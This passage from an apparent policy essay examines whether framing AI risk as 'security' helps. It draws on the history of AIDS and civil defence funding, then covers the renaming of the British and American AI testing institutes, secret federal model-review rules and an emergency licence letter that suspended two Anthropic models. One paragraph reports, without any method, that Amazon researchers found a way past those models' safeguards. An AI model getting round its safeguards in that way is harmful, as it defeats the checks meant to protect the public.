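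Selgelid and Enemark, in *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*, share Wæver's worry that the word "security" loses its force when people use it too loosely. Reserving the word for diseases that spread rapidly is one way to prevent this, but it would probably exclude AIDS, which spreads slowly and has killed tens of millions of people. An engineered virus would easily qualify, as would Ebola, which was the subject of a Security Council resolution in 2014, according to *Dimensions of Health Security*.

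### The backlash after 2007

By 2007 critics were asking whether AIDS received too much money compared with other diseases. Roger England argued in the *British Medical Journal* that HIV caused 3.7% of deaths but received 25% of international healthcare aid, and that separate AIDS programmes took staff away from ordinary health services. He wanted more spent on bed nets, immunisation and childhood diseases. Yu and colleagues disagreed about the effect on health services and found that AIDS money had increased access to other care in many poorly served areas. The economist Jeffrey Sachs thought the real problem was too little spending on everything else.

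Britain then reassigned part of its AIDS budget to maternal and child health and to health systems, and the Netherlands cut its AIDS spending by $70 million. The value of grants recommended for approval at the Global Fund fell by 35% between 2008 and 2009. The financial crisis explains some of this, and Smith and Whiteside trace the backlash to the special treatment of AIDS as a whole, of which the security argument was only one part. Still, the size of the response drew criticism. Officials had presented AIDS as a unique emergency, and critics could point to other diseases that killed more people. The spending was hard to defend on those terms once the sense of emergency faded.

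Several reformers proposed widening the Global Fund to cover health systems and other diseases. This would have given AIDS programmes more allies but less money reserved for them. FEMA faced the same trade-off when it combined preparation for wars and storms.

### Conditions for gain and loss

Of the issues joined in these cases, only the fight over gay rights in the 1980s divided people as sharply as rules on offensive images do now. Political parties agree that hurricanes and nerve gas are harmful. The CISA case is therefore better evidence about partisan anger, while the older cases are more useful for judging when joined work is practical and what happens to its funding and credibility.

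Civil defence gained most from natural disasters when the same people and equipment could deal with both. An evacuation route works for a flood or a missile warning, and fighting house fires gives volunteers practice they would otherwise lack. AI companies can likewise use some of the same filters and training methods against catastrophic and content harms. There is much less overlap in a government institute that tests models for weapons uplift, because a biologist who judges whether a model could help someone make a virus learns almost nothing useful from judging cartoons.

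It also helped that storms were frequent and nobody doubted the harm they did. In AI, harms to children fit this description better than bias or misinformation does. But storms mostly increased support for local organisations and storm relief, and Congress remained unwilling to pay for the nuclear plans. This supports the concern that parents' groups that join over child protection might not go on to defend testing AI models for weapons risks.

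Including a divisive issue can be worthwhile if the more serious work depends on it, as HIV testing depended on patients' trust. Supporters of a broad AI agenda would have to show a similar dependence for contested content rules, for example that weapons safeguards fail more often without them.

One of the joined issues lost money whenever a recent disaster made the other seem more important. FEMA shifted from war planning to natural disasters after Hurricane Andrew, and from natural disasters to terrorism after 2001. The first shift happened despite Congress's rule that disaster work must not detract from preparing for attack. A separate budget and staff would probably protect an AI institute's tests for weapons risks from the next chatbot scandal better than a promise in its founding documents would.

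The most serious loss came when a shared name let people treat good evidence for one danger as evidence for another. In Iraq, a plausible belief about chemical weapons made a weak claim about nuclear weapons more persuasive, and the failure to find either made later warnings harder to believe. Under the "AI safety" label, people could easily make the same mistake by taking biased answers as evidence that a model can help someone make a pathogen, or a low rate of offensive replies as evidence that it can't. An institute that works on both dangers can avoid this by reporting the evidence for each separately, including how uncertain it is.

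## What happened after governments dropped the word "safety"

Britain and the United States both took "safety" out of the names of their AI institutes in 2025, less than four months apart. These changes are the closest thing to a real test of the argument that a "security" label would bring faster action, more money and less party conflict. The test is imperfect because only Britain put "security" in the new name. The United States chose "standards and innovation", although most of its institute's remaining work concerned national security.

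### What the British institute kept and gave up

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the institute would study serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

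Kyle grouped child sexual abuse with bioweapons and excluded two subjects that divide the parties. California and OpenAI, by contrast, both leave AI-made sexual images of children out of the category of extreme risk. Kyle's list reflects what the parties agree on more closely than how many people could die, since it includes fraud, which rarely causes deaths.

He also kept loss of control among the risks to be addressed. The letter cites a warning from the 2025 International AI Safety Report that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. So the British plan, at least on paper, did not neglect accidents in favour of enemies, although Wæver's account of security policy would predict that it would.

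In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That claim is inconsistent with the institute's founding plans, which covered bias and discrimination. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set it up, had promised to examine "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle also said the work "won't change". That could still be roughly true if the institute had never done much on bias, in which case he mainly dropped a commitment rather than existing work.

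Kyle also wrote in the letter that the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations", but he cited no survey. Foreign policy may have mattered as much. That week, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international agreement on AI at a summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Kyle's letter does not confirm that he wanted to please Washington, but removing "safety" from the name was unlikely to harm relations.

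### Objections to the British change

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias out of the AI Security Institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. He too was predicting a spillover, but from neglecting bias rather than from paying attention to it. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics.

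Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was worried instead about the renamed institute's planned work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. She feared that officials might give military AI "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" under "the banner of security", and she wanted testing to be independent of partnerships with companies. A security label can therefore also create opponents, including people who take dangerous systems very seriously.

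The institute's later work gives some support to Kyle's claim of continuity. By early 2026 it had reportedly found several serious weaknesses that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, which the developer fixed before releasing the model. It also kept studying some effects on society beyond weapons and crime, although the government had excluded bias and free speech. In December 2025 it published research showing that training a model to be politically persuasive could make it up to 51% more persuasive but less accurate. Another study found that nearly a tenth of people in Britain used systems such as chatbots for emotional purposes every week.

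The bias work is harder to trace. Kyle said his department would deal with bias through its Fairness Innovation Challenge programme and its work on AI assurance, which checks that organisations adopt AI responsibly. Seventeen months later a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department and moved the institute into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Kyle's commitment on bias now depends on whoever took over the department's other projects.

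### The first American renaming

The American institute changed its name twice. The table sets its name beside the main federal decisions and events of the period.

| Date | Name of the institute | Decision or event |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI Safety Institute | Trump cancels Biden's executive order on AI |
| June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Lutnick announces the new name |
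| July 2025 | CAISI | Trump signs an order against "ideological biases" in the government's AI |
| March 2026 | CAISI | The Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| April 2026 | CAISI | Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos model |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Three more companies agree to early testing |
| 2 June 2026 | CAISI | Trump orders a voluntary review of models before release |
| By 12 October 2026 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | The second new name is in use |

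In late May 2025 the administration was planning to keep "safety" in the institute's name and call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). An early draft of the announcement gave it largely the same duties as before. Less than a week later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced CAISI instead and complained about censorship. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that CAISI's main role was also "more or less the same".

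The draft suggests that the work did not have to lose its old label to survive, since officials who were ready to keep both the duties and the word "safety" cannot have thought the label would end the work. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that the continued mission reflected bipartisan support. His group wanted the centre to survive, so it had reason to present the news that way. The new name may still have helped by letting Trump's officials adopt an institution that the Biden administration had founded.

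Federal AI policy still covered contested content after the renaming, but the government now objected to a different kind of bias. The next month, Trump signed the order often described as a ban on "woke AI". It was meant to keep the government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The administration had attacked the old institute over censorship, and it was now setting its own conditions on what a model could say if the government was to buy it.

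The centre kept testing models after its name changed. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to Claims Journal (2026). That count starts in 2024, so it includes evaluations done under both the old and new names.

### From blacklisting Anthropic to testing its rivals

Little new action followed the name change for most of the first year. In July 2025 the administration pledged to work with companies on testing models for national security risks, but it did not reach agreements fulfilling that pledge until May 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026).

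Meanwhile, the Pentagon used the language of security against Anthropic, which had sought limits on how the military would use its models. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, said firms using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

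In April, Anthropic revealed Mythos and gave it only to selected partners. The company said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* recounts that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives. By early May, the White House was preparing guidance that would let agencies bypass the Pentagon's designation and use Anthropic's new models. Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did.

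Some officials wanted to go further. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, floated a licensing system like the one for new medicines. The White House planned a signing ceremony for a more modest order on 21 May, but withdrew the order at the last minute after technology executives objected. The version Trump signed on 2 June asks developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days, down from 90 in the earlier draft. It is voluntary and states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had secured the shorter period and the voluntary terms while others pushed for a mandatory system, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*.

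### Why the centre became CAISSI

The second renaming almost certainly resulted from Trump's order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", since the centre's name contained "AI". It had nothing to do with safety or content rules. Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since July 2025. On 22 September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would now say "Super Intelligence", and a week later he signed the order, which told the executive branch to use that term instead. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, connects the campaign with Trump's wish to project dominance. The centre's new name was in use by 12 October, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

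The order's stated reason for the new term is that it better captures the technology's promise. *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) reports that leaders in government and industry also worried about a public backlash against AI and data centres. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) points out that the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever American law already called artificial intelligence. The new term therefore presumably covers ordinary software such as film recommendation programs.

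Few people seem to have been persuaded. In a YouGov poll that Lawler cites, 53% thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence". The poll came in the week of the order and was about vocabulary, so it doesn't measure support for testing. But it suggests that a president cannot quickly change what the public calls something. The same would probably apply to a new name for preventing AI catastrophes.

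### New names or new capabilities

The order of events strongly suggests that AI capabilities, rather than the name changes, shifted policy. The first renaming came ten months before Mythos, while the administration was removing rules. Policy changed direction in April and May 2026, within weeks of Mythos, which alarmed the banks, and the name stayed the same during those months. The second renaming came almost four months after the June order.

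Most Americans also wanted more regulation, and midterm elections were approaching, which added pressure to act. But the public was already uneasy before April, and that unease would not explain why the order deals with hacking when voters worried more about jobs and children. Mythos was not enough to overcome the industry's objections either. CSIS concludes that concern about the model did "very little to change the overall approach of the administration".

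Supporters of the security label can still reasonably point out that the July 2025 pledge to test for national security risks preceded Mythos, and that CAISI could sign agreements quickly in May because it already had scientists and experience. Treating the work as national security may have helped keep that capacity in place under a government that disliked regulation. If so, the label helped preserve the government's ability to respond, although alarm about Mythos prompted the response.

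The security approach also influenced the government's response. The June order gives leading roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and tells them to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, but it does not set up an equivalent for biological weapons. CAISI does test models for biological and chemical risks, as Tom's Hardware reports, but its scientists focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks on infrastructure, according to Rozen and Godoy. That focus is a problem for anyone who hopes that security agencies will prevent an engineered epidemic, because nobody can safely demonstrate a pandemic the way a company can demonstrate a model hacking real software.

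### Testing rules that the public cannot read

The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary review, and the White House said they had met the deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had read it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished in September.

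Some companies had seen the secret AI review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the preview mostly left out open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use. A large company that knows the framework's threshold can plan a release around it, while a smaller rival has to guess. A coalition from left and right called for the framework to be published, so groups that disagree about what AI should say can evidently agree that the government should not judge models by secret rules.

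*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported on 3 September that the non-profit group Protect Democracy had sued several agencies for the documents. Less than two weeks later, the government released 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that they revealed almost nothing. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

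Some of this secrecy is sensible, because published tests could help hackers or let developers train models to pass them. But naming the companies that have read a framework would not help hackers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also criticises the NSA director's dual role in helping set the standard and deciding which models meet it, which leaves no outside expert to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. Their staff can already handle classified work, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. This would keep the benchmark secret while reducing the need to trust the agency's own judgement.

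Critics of securitization predicted several harms, and the evidence is clearest for secrecy. The order caused it fairly directly by putting intelligence and security officials in charge of a classified process.

### An institute that stopped reporting results

CAISI's own silence has more possible causes. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. Earlier that year it had been open about some of its work, and its parent agency, NIST, published findings from an April evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

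The centre was also short of leaders and money. In April the administration pushed out Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute receives. With these shortages, it might publish less even if nobody ordered it to.

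Some publishing has resumed. In October Scale, which tests AI models and supplies training data, released DualChem, a benchmark of chemistry risks and the first from its partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). NIST has also asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring "SI-driven uplift", a phrase that uses the president's new vocabulary. These documents help other scientists run better tests, but the public can't learn from them how a particular company's model performed.

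The low budget counts against the prediction that governments spend more once they treat AI as a security matter. Britain spends far more, but one year's budgets cannot show whether the word "security" contributed to the difference. In June 2026, a US House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, is a Republican, which is a modest sign that work begun under Democrats can continue under Republicans.

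### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming compulsory licences, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any "foreign person", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting down both models for everyone. Fable 5 became available to the public again on 30 June.

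According to Rasser, Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a way past the models' safeguards, Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to Bessent, and the letter followed within about a day. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and it is unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's claim. A year earlier, Lutnick himself had called national security a cover for regulation.

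The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a doubtful legal basis because the software stays in the United States when someone abroad queries a model on an American server. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

This is the nearest American example of the exceptional measures that securitization theory describes. Officials stopped access to two of the most capable models in the world almost overnight, with no new law. Supporters of a security approach might see that speed as a gain if the flaw was as dangerous as officials feared, but the public cannot tell whether it was. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was only three months old, and Rasser acknowledges that some people would call the letter retaliation. He argues that the process was wrong even if the evidence was sound, and wants a security review agency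 with its own legal powers and protection against capture by companies or politicians.

### Who the American testers answer to

Control over the testers has also moved towards the president. In about April 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two men, according to Reuters. In November two former government officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, ABC News reported.

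Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. No such case has become public, though one would be hard to detect while the centre keeps its results private. Others think that staff closer to the president could win more attention and money. Britain's institute still publishes research even though it is now part of the prime minister's own office, so working close to political leaders does not have to prevent publication.

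The intelligence services have also gained influence. In October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vice President Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). None of these changes needed a vote in Congress. Because Congress has never put the centre into law, it has little protection from the executive under any name.

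### Whether Britain has to wait its turn

The June order also affects allies. It asks developers to let the American government examine a powerful model before they release it to other "trusted partners". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, interprets this as an exclusive preview "ahead of anyone else". A company that followed the order closely would therefore make the British institute wait, even though that institute has more money and, at present, steadier leadership. This is an inference from the order, not evidence that British testers have lost their place.

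Lutnick's letter was a more direct obstacle while it was in force. British government scientists are foreign persons too, so on its face the letter barred Anthropic from giving them either model without a licence. If they had been checking the flaw that Amazon reported, the letter could have interrupted work that served American security, although it was meant as a security measure itself.

Cooperation among allies has otherwise continued. The two institutes ran a joint test after both had dropped "safety" from their names. They also belong to an international network that has also dropped the word and now describes its subject as AI measurement, evaluation and science. NIST lists the network's other members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China is not a member, so the network's survival does not indicate whether rival governments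 would warn each other about a dangerous model.
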